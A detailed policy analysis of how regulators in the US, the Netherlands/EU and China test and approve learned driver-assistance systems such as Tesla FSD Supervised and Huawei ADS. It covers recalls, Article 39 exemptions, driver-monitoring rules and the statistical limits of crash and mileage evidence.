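Tesla can update its cars' software over the air. A recall is a legal process for correcting a safety defect, in which the manufacturer must notify NHTSA and the owners. A manufacturer can carry out a recall through an over-the-air update, but it can also send an update without announcing a recall. In both FSD inquiries, NHTSA asked Tesla whether it intended to file a recall for each relevant update and, if not, why.

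NHTSA sometimes accepts a software update without a recall. In April 2026, it closed an inquiry into nearly 2.6 million Teslas with Actually Smart Summon, a feature for moving the car by remote control. *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* (Goytia, 2026) reports that NHTSA linked the feature only to low-speed incidents and considered Tesla's software changes sufficient. Some of those changes aimed to reduce errors caused by snow or condensation on the cameras, according to Insurance Journal. That may justify closing a case about low-speed incidents, but crashes at motorway speeds call for stronger evidence that a fix works.

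Crash counts can't provide that evidence quickly. Suppose a fault causes an average of six reported crashes a year. If an update had no effect, there would still be a 22% chance of three months without a reported crash and a 5% chance of six. Fog and low sun also vary with the seasons, so a summer without reported crashes would be even weaker evidence.

A partial fix is much harder to confirm. If an update prevented a third of these crashes, the average would fall from six a year to four. Detecting that drop with 80% probability would take about eight years, even if nothing else changed. Tesla would probably have replaced the software many times by then.

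NHTSA could get a faster answer by asking Tesla to run the old and new warning software on recordings of the nine crashes and compare when each version issues a warning. This open-loop test works reasonably well for a warning, because the software only has to recognise the glare or fog in the images. An update to the driving policy would need a closed-loop test.

Tesla may have used the nine crashes to develop the update, so good results on those crashes alone could be misleading. NHTSA would also need recordings of driving in poor visibility that Tesla had not used in training, and recordings of ordinary drives to count false alarms.

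## The European approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised

More than two million Teslas in the United States had FSD Supervised by the time NHTSA opened its visibility inquiry. In Europe, Tesla had to convince a public authority that the system was safe enough before releasing it. The Dutch authority, RDW, examined it for more than 18 months and approved it for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. No other authority is publicly known to have assessed an end-to-end driving system in such depth, but RDW has published only an outline of its work.

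### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect in September 2024 and sets minimum requirements for driver assistance systems. To approve a system, the authority audits the maker's documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The maker must also monitor the system after sale. Simulation is optional, but a maker that relies on it must show that its simulator is credible.

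The wording of each requirement shows how strictly it applies. "The system shall" means that the car must comply in every relevant test, while "shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which it can't. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that are hard to verify from the car's performance, so the authority checks the design instead, for example by analysing the control strategies. The traffic-light requirement uses this last wording. An end-to-end policy contains no written red-light rule to analyse, so the assessor has to rely on driving tests, although the regulation treats these as the harder way to verify the requirement.

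The rules on driver monitoring are much more exact. If a driver looks away from the road at 100 km/h, the car must give a warning within 5 seconds, or about 140 metres, and a stronger one with sound or vibration within another 3 seconds. Within 5 seconds of the stronger warning, it must tell the driver to take control immediately. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must start bringing itself to a safe stop within 10 seconds of the stronger warning. By then, it could have travelled 500 metres since the driver looked away. Carmakers can choose shorter times.

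An assessor can check these times with a stopwatch, but they don't show whether the driver is paying attention. The regulation's introduction acknowledges that monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. It also notes that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and may supervise it less closely.

### The Article 39 exemption

The original regulation required a warning soon after a driver let go of the wheel and had no provisions for manoeuvres that the car starts. Amendments in force since September 2025 allow hands-free driving and such manoeuvres on motorways, according to the Dutch Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), a letter from the infrastructure minister to parliament. The minister expected the UN forum to adopt further amendments in June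 2026 that would let cars start manoeuvres on all roads. FSD Supervised combines such manoeuvres with hands-free driving in cities and on rural roads, which goes beyond those further amendments, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026).

Tesla therefore used an exemption. Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) lets a maker seek approval for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The maker must explain the conflict and present test results proving that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. A national authority can then approve it provisionally for its own country, and other EU countries can accept that approval in writing. EU-wide approval requires authorisation from the European Commission.

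Under this test, a maker that wants an exemption from a rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel has to show that hands-free driving with a camera watching the driver is at least as safe as hands-on driving with assistance. It doesn't have to show that either is safer than driving without assistance.

RDW's public claims have gone further than the legal test. In April, RDW described FSD Supervised as "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it called the system "at least as safe", without explaining the change. Both times, RDW attributed this to the strict monitoring of the driver, not to the quality of the driving.

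RDW also pointed to precedents, including Ford's Article 39 approval for hands-free motorway driving with BlueCruise. These are only partly comparable, because a motorway has no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that the Netherlands had never admitted a system like Tesla's.

### What RDW measured and what it checked

Tesla put public pressure on RDW during the assessment. In November 2025, after Tesla named the authority in a post on X, RDW replied that Tesla was due to demonstrate in February 2026 that the system met the required standards. When Tesla later announced another expected approval date, RDW responded again, although it normally doesn't comment on applications.

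RDW did more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of its own testing on tracks and public roads, using its own measuring equipment. The tests included busy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather. RDW has not published how many different situations the runs covered or how often the car failed. If the runs covered 50 situations 20 times each and the car passed them all, its true failure rate in any one situation could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

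The assessment also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system. RDW can't have driven that distance itself in 3,000 hours, which would require an average of 600 km/h, so nearly all of it must have come from other test cars. RDW says it validated how Tesla collected its data and checked that the data were complete, verifiable and accurate. Its data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. These checks make fabricated or missing records less likely, but they can't fix a comparison that was set up unfairly.

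The comparison was between test vehicles with FSD Supervised and customers' recent Tesla models without it. Using recent models largely removes the effect of vehicle age, but RDW has not said who drove the test vehicles. If the drivers were trained testers, as in Tesla's trials on fixed city routes, they probably supervised more carefully than customers would.

The distance, 1.8 million km, was also too short to compare crashes. At the rate Tesla later reported for manual driving in Europe (627 crashes in about 1.3 billion km), manually driven cars would average 0.9 crashes over that distance and have a 42% chance of none. A crash-free record would therefore be very weak evidence that FSD Supervised was as safe as manual driving. A useful comparison would need to use more frequent events, such as hard braking or drifting out of the lane. RDW has not named the measures it used.

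### Whether RDW examined the network

Neither of RDW's explanations mentions the network's weights, internal signals or training data. RDW had more than black-box access, because Regulation 171 requires the maker to document the system's basic design, its intended operating limits and how it detects them. RDW may also have asked about the network in confidence, but there is no public sign that it did, and its description of the assessment covers only driving tests and driving data.

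With this kind of evidence, RDW could find common faults. If the car mishandled one roundabout in ten, 1,000 varied runs would very probably have revealed it. RDW could also measure directly whether the warnings came on time and whether drivers could override the steering without too much force. It was much less likely to find a fault that occurs once in 100,000 junctions, or reliance on a false cue, such as stopping at red lights only because the cars ahead have stopped. Access to the training data would have made such reliance easier to suspect.

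Overreliance was even harder to assess because it develops in ordinary owners over months of uneventful driving, and no Dutch customer had used the system before approval. RDW could show that the car warned a driver who looked away, but not how often Dutch owners would look away after a year of using the system.

### What remains secret

RDW has not published its test reports, Tesla's data or the statistical analysis. It says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval, and that it issues about 50,000 approvals a year under the same rules. The public loses little from this secrecy when the approval is for a headlamp, because the regulation sets out the test and the pass mark. In an Article 39 case, however, the authority has to judge whether the evidence proves equivalent safety, so keeping the evidence secret also hides the standard that RDW applied.

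Under Article 39, RDW had to send the Commission and every other EU country a file with the test descriptions and results, so their experts can check RDW's reasoning, although independent researchers can't.

Members of the Dutch parliament have asked for more openness about the approval. In June, after Reuters criticised the safety statistics Tesla had sent to regulators, the MP Habtamu de Hoop questioned Karremans. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, the transcript of that session, Karremans conceded that there were grounds to doubt the statistics but said they had played no part in RDW's assessment. Asked whether anyone had independently verified RDW's research, he replied that RDW had carried it out independently, which did not answer the question. He would not promise to release the data and refused to pause the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving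 cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW also denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

### ETSC's nine questions

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council sent RDW a letter with nine questions, which it published as *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). The table compares the questions with RDW's public explanations, some of which predate the letter.

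| ETSC's question | What RDW has said publicly |
|---|---|
| 1. Can RDW publish evidence that the system improves safety beyond emergency braking and lane-keeping features that EU law already requires? | It has described its assessment but published no such evidence |
| 2. How does the car judge that a driver's hands are "available", and what if the driver is holding a phone? | Sensors monitor the eyes and hands, with no further detail |
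| 3. How accurate is the monitoring, and how does hands-free driving affect reaction times? | No figures |
| 4. Did RDW test the system in other EU countries, and how did it verify equal safety there? | The 1.8 million km were "driven in Europe", with no breakdown by country |
| 5. Do the parts outside the exemption meet the current version of Regulation 171, and did RDW consider the coming amendments? | The system meets "the applicable requirements", with no list of exemptions |
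| 6. How does RDW monitor the system in use, and do the regulation's reporting duties apply? | The European duties apply, and Tesla must report monthly |
| 7. Did RDW know about the American investigations, and how did it address the faults? | The American and European versions are not comparable |
| 8. May drivers use the system at night, and did RDW test it in the dark? | It mentions extreme weather but not darkness |
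| 9. How did RDW assess overreliance during weeks or months of use? | It points to strict driver monitoring and mentions no long-term study |

Only the sixth question has a reasonably full answer. RDW's point about the American investigations is fair, because different software may not have the same faults. But if the two versions differ too much for American crashes to be evidence against the European one, then the billions of miles driven in America aren't evidence of its safety either.

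RDW probably has a better answer to the seventh question than it has published, because Regulation 171 requires makers to document every limit of the system that the car can't detect and justify why those limits don't make driving unsafe. If FSD Supervised can't always detect that glare has degraded its cameras, as NHTSA suspects of the American version, Tesla should have told RDW and explained why the system was still safe. Publishing that part of the file would address one of the critics' most serious concerns.

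The Dutch minister and ETSC cite different evidence on the first question. The minister's letter cites research showing that driver assistance, a category that includes features such as emergency braking that act only in danger, has a mostly positive effect on safety. ETSC cites the American insurance research that found no convincing benefit from partial automation beyond what such features already provide. Both findings can be true, and neither directly concerns FSD Supervised. RDW claims that "correct" use improves safety, but this leaves out the main worry that drivers will gradually stop using the system correctly.

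On 12 June, ETSC (2026) wrote to national ministers, urging them not to accept the Dutch approval without public answers and safety evidence from Dutch roads. It stressed that it did not oppose the technology in principle.

### Speeding and the changes Tesla made

The clearest conflict with existing rules concerned speed. The original Regulation 171 forbids systems that let drivers set a default margin above the speed limit. FSD Supervised allowed a margin of up to 50%, so the car could drive at 75 km/h where the limit was 50. If a car braking from 50 km/h would stop just short of a pedestrian, the same car braking equally hard from the same place at 75 km/h would hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h.

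Sweden indicated in June that it might oppose the approval because of how the system handled speed limits (ETSC, 2026). France first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, then announced its own tests. Officials in several Nordic countries told Reuters that they had doubts about the system's behaviour on icy roads and thought its name could mislead drivers.

Tesla responded in the autumn by renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving and asking RDW to approve a 10% cap on the speed margin. Afonso reports that RDW approved the cap in early November. Starting from 55 km/h, the car in the example would hit the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, adds that the margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and that attention warnings come sooner.

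Scrutiny from other countries led to improvements that RDW had not required when it approved the system. All of them are easy to specify and check. For example, engineers can write a speed cap as a simple rule outside the network, and any tester can confirm that it works. But none of the announced changes deals with what the policy has learned.

Some reported faults are much harder to fix with a rule. Within two weeks of the approval, a Dutch driver posted a video in which the system crossed a solid white line to change lanes for no clear reason. The Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour. One video doesn't show how often the car does this, but together with the Danish finding it suggests that even modest outside testing can find faults that remained after 18 months of official assessment.

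### Monitoring after approval

For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that RDW was still receiving the monthly reports in late November and had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April. Frequent reports shorten the time a common fault can go unnoticed, an advantage over waiting for complaints.

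Under Regulation 171, a maker must quickly report any crash in which someone needed medical help or an airbag or similar protection deployed, if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. NHTSA's equivalent window is 30 seconds. The regular reports to RDW must also include the distance driven, how often the system switched itself off, how often it stopped the car because the driver did not respond, and how much driving took place above the speed limit.

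The list omits driver interventions, so a month in which drivers prevented 500 crashes by braking could look the same in the reports as one in which the system drove perfectly. It also omits illegal lane changes, unless they end in a serious crash. The regulation allows an authority and a manufacturer to agree on additional information, and RDW may have done so, but it has not published the contents of the reports.

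RDW seems to use a narrow definition of a relevant incident. From April to August, Tesla counted 12 crashes with the system on in five European countries, almost certainly including the Netherlands. If Dutch owners kept up their initial pace, they drove about half of the total distance. Assuming the same crash risk per kilometre in every country, the chance that all 12 crashes happened outside the Netherlands is about one in 4,000. More likely, some happened there and RDW did not consider them relevant, either because they were minor or because the system was not to blame.

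It is less clear who would investigate a serious crash. ETSC points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB, so a fatal crash in Lithuania or Belgium might never lead to an independent technical report. When a Swiss representative asked in July whether RDW would analyse monitoring data for the countries that had accepted its approval, RDW said it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there.

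Software updates also complicate approval. A manufacturer must notify the authority of changes to the approved type, and the authority can accept a change without new tests if it considers appreciable adverse effects unlikely. It can reasonably judge this for a lower speed cap, but nobody can judge it for a retrained policy from the documents alone. RDW has not explained which of its 1,000 test runs, if any, it repeats when Tesla retrains the network.

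### The vote on 15 December

Lithuania was the first country to accept the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium and Denmark joined in June. Italy's acceptance in November brought the total to 12 of the EU's 27 members, probably counting the Netherlands. Germany, which has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, had not accepted the approval by early December.

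To approve the system across the EU, the Commission needs the support of the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, which is made up of member states. At least 15 countries representing at least 65% of the EU's population have to vote in favour. Most of the countries that have accepted the approval are small, so the population requirement may be harder to meet. Accepting the system nationally also doesn't oblige a country to vote for it.

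France's decision has made approval more likely. On 4 December, its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote in favour, as Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports. France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and a prompt response to drivers' feedback. On 3 December, Elon Musk said he expected EU approval that month.

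A vote on 15 December is still uncertain. The Commission had already postponed the committee's meeting to that date (The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026)), and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote then only as possible. Jakobi reports that the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and that the Commission said in a letter that further technical changes were necessary before EU-wide approval. It is unclear how many of these changes Tesla has already made.

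If the Commission formally refuses authorisation, the Dutch approval ends six months later, along with the national acceptances that depend on it. A vote that falls short of the majority would not by itself start the six months, which under Article 39 begin with the Commission's decision. The Commission could also authorise the system with restrictions, such as a limit on the number of vehicles. Such a limit would give regulators time to gather evidence before the whole European fleet had the system, but no published account of the negotiations mentions one.

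ETSC objects that the committee meets in private and that road-safety groups cannot formally take part. The secrecy matters more than usual because the decision could affect other carmakers as well as Tesla. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) explains that if the Commission authorises the system, it must propose changes to Regulation 171 to accommodate the technology. The United Kingdom and Japan have asked for a pause in expanding that regulation until there is more experience with the systems it already allows. If the UN forum adopted the changes, other carmakers could seek approval for hands-free city driving under the ordinary rules, without having to prove equivalent safety under Article 39.

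## Huawei ADS and China's mandatory standards

Like European countries, China requires permission before a new type of car goes on sale, but for years its policy on driving automation mainly promoted the technology. According to *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, a law-firm commentary (段, 王 and colleagues, 2023), 11 government departments set a goal in 2020 of producing Level 3 cars at scale by 2025. The national standards for driver assistance that followed in 2024 were only recommendations.

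The approach changed in 2025. On 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three people. Xiaomi said the car had been travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over, but the car hit the barrier seconds later at about 97 km/h.

On 16 April, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) met nearly 60 representatives of the car industry. Reuters, which saw a transcript, reported that carmakers could no longer advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". They also had to stop using customers to test new features, and needed approval before updating the systems in cars already on the road. An update that corrects a safety defect counts as a recall in China. In September 2025, for example, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s and corrected their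 driver assistance with a software update.

Enforcement has since become stricter. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled with the help of language models, reports that four agencies began a year-long campaign in August 2026. The agencies are checking whether makers have tested their systems adequately and kept the logs that investigators need, and whether their advertising matches what the cars can do.

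The limits on public trials protect customers from immature software but also remove a source of evidence, because customers' cars cover far more distance than a maker's own test drivers can. Waiting for approval may also leave a known fault in customers' cars for longer.

### Three classes of driver assistance

China's national standards authorities approved GB 47955-2026, a compulsory standard for driver assistance, on 27 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 in *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). In the first half of 2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China had driver assistance, and more than 30% had a version that follows a navigation route. 孙 (2026) explains in *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准发布* that a standard was needed because products varied widely in ability, their limits were unclear and drivers often misused them.

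MIIT (工业和信息化部) published a full draft, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), in September 2025. The national automotive standards committee (全国汽车标准化技术委员会) explained it in drafting notes, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025). Some of the draft's numbers may have changed in the final standard, but Gasgoo's *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements* describes the same main elements in the version submitted for approval in April 2026.

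The standard divides driver assistance into three classes. Basic single-lane systems keep the car in its lane, and basic multi-lane systems also change lanes when the driver tells them to. Both work only on motorways and urban expressways. Navigation-assisted systems can do more and may also work on other roads, where they must at least be able to drive straight through a junction and respond to traffic lights. Huawei ADS and FSD Supervised both belong in this last class when they drive in cities. The standard doesn't cover parking.

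Under the draft, new types of car must comply from January 2027, while types already approved have until January 2028. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the data-recording rules apply a year later in each case. The standards committee allowed this extra time because new hardware takes about two years to develop.

### Staged tests at full speed

Test laboratories run up to 46 tests on a track and repeat 16 of them at night if the system works in the dark. In most of these tests, the car travels at the highest speed its driver can set, such as 120 km/h on a motorway. The draft includes the following situations:

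| Situation | Set-up | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned car | A car lies on its side across the lane | No collision |
| Cut-in | A car 50 km/h slower moves into the lane, with 1.5 seconds left before a collision | No collision |
| Hidden stationary car | The car ahead starts to move aside 3 seconds before it would hit a stationary car | No collision |
| Roadworks | Cones close the lane | No collision |
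| Cardboard box | A 50 cm cube stands in the lane | No collision, or a safe impact speed |
| Crossing traffic | A car approaches from the left at 40 km/h as the tested car turns left | No collision |
| Traffic light | The light turns yellow when the car is 90 to 110 metres away, and red 3 seconds later | A safe response to the light |

The cut-in is fairly demanding. When the other car has finished moving over, the gap is about 21 metres and closing at 13.9 m/s. The tested car must brake at 4.6 m/s² to avoid a collision if it starts at that moment, or at 6.9 m/s² if it waits another half-second. A policy that detects the other car drifting across can start braking earlier and more gently.

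In the traffic-light test, a car at 80 km/h would be at least 23 metres from the stop line when the light turned red, so it has to stop. The draft describes no other vehicles in the scene, so a policy that has learned to stop only behind other cars would probably fail. The light turns green after 30 seconds, so the test would also detect a policy that stops correctly but fails to set off again.

In other tests, a child crosses from behind a vehicle, by day and at night. The draft also requires any system that handles roundabouts to be able to leave them, which six cars failed to do in Dongchedi's tests. Automatic emergency braking may help a car pass a collision test, so a pass, like Euro NCAP's Safety Backup score, is evidence about the whole car but not necessarily about the driving policy.

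Laboratories also test whether a system detects when conditions exceed its limits. If a maker says its system works in fog with visibility down to 200 metres, the laboratory reduces visibility to about 150 metres and records whether the car prompts the driver to take control. This would test for the kind of fault NHTSA suspects in FSD Supervised, although the draft has no equivalent test for low sun.

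After the track tests, the car spends 72 hours on each type of public road where the system works, for a total of 144 hours if the system covers both motorways and cities. By the same calculation as for clean mileage, 72 hours without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one per 24 hours.

### A written rule for changing lanes

The draft also contains rules that don't depend on a staged situation. Before changing lanes, the system must leave enough room for a faster vehicle approaching from behind. The drafting notes give the minimum distance as

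S = (vᵣ − v)t + (vᵣ − v)²/(2a) + v × 1 second,

where v is the speed of the car changing lanes, vᵣ is the speed of the vehicle behind, t is the time before that vehicle starts to brake and a is its braking, set at 3 m/s². The last term leaves a one-second gap after the two speeds match. The value of t is 0.4 seconds if the system has already tracked the vehicle for at least a second, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. For a car at 80 km/h with another approaching at 120 km/h, the minimum is about 47 or 58 metres.

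If the sensors detect nothing behind the car, the system must assume that a vehicle is at the limit of their range, travelling at the speed limit or 120 km/h, whichever is lower. A manufacturer can put this rule in a runtime check outside the learned policy, and a tester can verify it by approaching the car from behind at known speeds and distances.

### Watching and training the driver

If a driver looks away, the draft requires the same sequence of warnings as UN Regulation 171 but gives the car longer to act on them. The car must begin stopping within 10 seconds of the instruction to take control, whereas the UN regulation counts the 10 seconds from the stronger warning before that instruction. By then the driver may have been looking away for 23 seconds, compared with 18 under the UN rules. At 100 km/h, the car could travel about 640 metres in that time instead of 500.

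The Chinese draft doesn't allow hands-free driving anywhere, while the latest version of the UN rules allows it on motorways. Under the draft, the system must warn drivers within 5 seconds of letting go of the wheel, or within 10 if it can tell that they are watching the road. A driver who repeatedly ignores the road loses access to the system for at least 30 minutes.

The driver-monitoring tests make inattention easier to detect than it is in real driving. They use at least three adults, who must not wear glasses, hats or masks or have noticeable facial hair, and who simulate inattention by closing their eyes. A car could pass but still miss an inattentive driver who is wearing sunglasses or looking at a phone. Ford's BlueCruise sometimes failed to detect drivers looking at a phone.

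Each time the car starts, it must check by biometrics or an account login that the driver has completed training. At least every 30 days, drivers must also confirm that they have read and understood the instructions, and they must do this while the car is stationary. A car can easily verify that someone pressed the right buttons, but this is weak evidence that the person will supervise properly months later.

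### What outsiders can check

A laboratory can check many of these requirements with an ordinary car, but others depend on information from the maker:

| Requirement | What a tester can check on the car | What needs the maker's documents or help |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | The staged situations | How the maker chose its hazards and acceptable risks |
| Recognising limits | Rain, fog, darkness and top speed | Limits the system can't detect, and why driving is still safe |
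| Monitoring the driver | The timing of warnings and lockouts | Which directions of gaze count as watching the road |
| Handling broken parts | Very little | Simulated sensor, power and communication faults |
| Recording data | Whether a staged event leaves a record | How the software decides that an event has occurred |
| Training the driver | Whether the car blocks untrained users | Very little |
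| Managing safety | Nothing | Risk management, development, production and monitoring after sale |

The maker must submit summaries of its hazard analysis, software architecture, safety measures and test results, and keep the detailed versions available for inspection. The final standard makes functional safety compulsory for driver assistance, according to Validas' *China makes ISO 26262 mandatory for L2 vehicles*, a supplier's blog post. Functional safety requirements are hard to assign to the parts of an end-to-end policy. The drafting notes don't list the network's weights or training data among the required documents, although the maker can offer other supporting data.

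The makers' documents can also determine the result of a road test. The draft requires a system to "aim" to obey traffic rules. If a car breaks a rule because of outside circumstances, the laboratory consults the documents to decide whether the car still complies. The requirement for traffic lights is stricter but covers only lights that the system has detected. A car that ran a red light it hadn't detected might not violate that requirement, although it would probably fail the track test.

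The draft requires data recording for driver assistance, which UN Regulation 171 doesn't. The system must not switch on unless its recorder is working. The draft's definition of a collision includes any impact the car detects with a pedestrian or cyclist, so it covers some crashes that Tesla's airbag-based count can miss.

### The standard for automated driving

On 4 August 2026, MIIT announced GB 44721-2026, a separate compulsory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Beijing Review's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard requires makers to manage safety throughout a product's life and to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. A Level 3 car must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

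The standard requires a safety case, which IGARR's *China* (2026) lists as being assessed alongside conformity tests in the version published that March. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. This benchmark is close to the UN's and equally hard to convert into a crash rate. The guide adds that MIIT considers the standard to cover all the core technical requirements of the new global regulation.

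A draft revision of China's road traffic law would also change who is responsible for traffic violations. If an automated car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible unless the company could show that the system was not involved. A car with only driver assistance would count as an ordinary car, so its driver would remain responsible.

### Who answers for Huawei's system

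Huawei supplies its system to carmakers, which build the cars and apply for permission to sell them. The draft standard for driver assistance requires the vehicle manufacturer to submit the safety analyses and declare that they match the development work. A carmaker that buys Huawei ADS therefore has to vouch for a policy that Huawei trained. A contract can settle which company pays if something goes wrong, but the carmaker can't assess the policy properly unless Huawei shares the evidence.

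According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, court guidance from September 2026 allows people harmed by a vehicle defect to claim against the car's producer or seller, and against the driver as well if the driver was also at fault. Courts can also order any company that controls driving records, which could include Huawei, to produce them.

The pilot scheme for Level 3 and 4 cars, which began in 2023, requires a carmaker and an operator to apply together, so Huawei, as a supplier, can't apply on its own. In December 2025, MIIT gave the first Level 3 permits to cars from Changan and Arcfox, for limited speeds on specified roads. A permit for one model wouldn't automatically cover Huawei's system in another, since the sensors and brakes may differ.

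According to Huawei figures reported in Gasgoo's *Combined Driving Assistance Penetration Hits 70%; Huawei Qiankun Exceeds 90%* (2026), 94.6% of active users used driver assistance in September 2026, and the total distance had reached 15.8 billion km. The 90% in the headline is the share of Huawei's active users who switch the system on, so it doesn't measure Huawei's market share and isn't comparable with the 70%, which is the share of new cars that have any driver assistance. The total distance is weak evidence of the current policy's safety without matching crash counts for each version.

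Chinese regulators have published nothing about Huawei ADS as detailed as NHTSA's inquiries into FSD Supervised. The lack of such a publication is weak evidence that the system has no serious faults, because carmakers carry out recalls in China, and a recall caused by Huawei's software could appear under the carmaker's name.

Huawei has publicly supported a cautious approach. Six days after MIIT's meeting in April 2025, it launched an initiative with 11 carmakers on driver-assistance safety. But the headline on its English product page, "Engineered for Autonomous Driving", would be hard to reconcile with the Chinese advertising limits if Huawei used it for customers in China.

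### Tesla in China

Chinese regulators cleared FSD Supervised earlier in 2026, and it has since had limited availability in China. EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026) reports that Musk expects a further approval in December, but it is unclear what this would change for drivers who already have the system.

Tesla may eventually need a different version for China. The draft standard forbids hands-free driving, which is central to the Dutch approval. It also forbids drivers from setting a default margin above the speed limit, which would rule out the 10% that Tesla now allows in Europe. Both rules are easy to implement outside the learned policy. If the final standard kept them and the draft's transition dates, a model approved before the end of 2026 could have until January 2028 to comply.

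### One set of tests for a changing policy

Regulators use fixed test situations for practical reasons. According to the drafting notes, driver assistance systems differ too much for one set of requirements, so the standard sets a minimum for each class. The committee took situations from UN Regulation 171, earlier Chinese standards and typical crashes. It chose to test at top speed to check that a car can handle the full range of speeds at which drivers can use the system. Fixed tests also give every maker the same target and let another laboratory repeat a test if the result is disputed.

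Six companies supplied cars to try out the tests in summer 2025, and the committee then adjusted some settings. This helped make the tests workable, but it could also have made them easier if the committee relaxed the settings at which those cars failed.

Laboratories run each situation only once. If a car had an independent 1% chance of failing each of the 62 daytime and night-time tests, it would still have a 54% chance of passing them all. Most testing is at top speed, which is enough only if lower speeds are easier. Braking distances are shorter at lower speeds, but a learned policy may react well to a car cutting in at 120 km/h and misjudge the same manoeuvre at 70 km/h. And because the draft specifies even the colour and size of the cardboard box, a maker can train its system on that box without improving much on other obstacles.

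An earlier pass is less informative after retraining, because the new policy may fail in a situation that the old one handled. Repeating all the tests after each update would be slow, since the 144 hours of road tests alone would take 18 days at eight hours a day. China has a separate compulsory standard for managing software updates, and GB 47955-2026 includes rules for deciding whether a changed car still counts as the same type. For end-to-end systems, authorities would need to apply those rules to the policy's behaviour as well as to hardware and listed functions.

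The fixed situations would be more useful for finding new faults. After each retraining, a maker could run them thousands of times in simulation, with varied speeds and objects, and compare the results with the previous version's. A laboratory could then repeat a random sample on a track. The draft already requires laboratories to assess the credibility of any simulation a maker submits as evidence.

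Chinese standards bodies have begun to treat end-to-end systems as a separate problem. On 10 November 2026, they published draft non-binding guidance on developing end-to-end models and on testing driving systems that use them, with comments due by 10 December.
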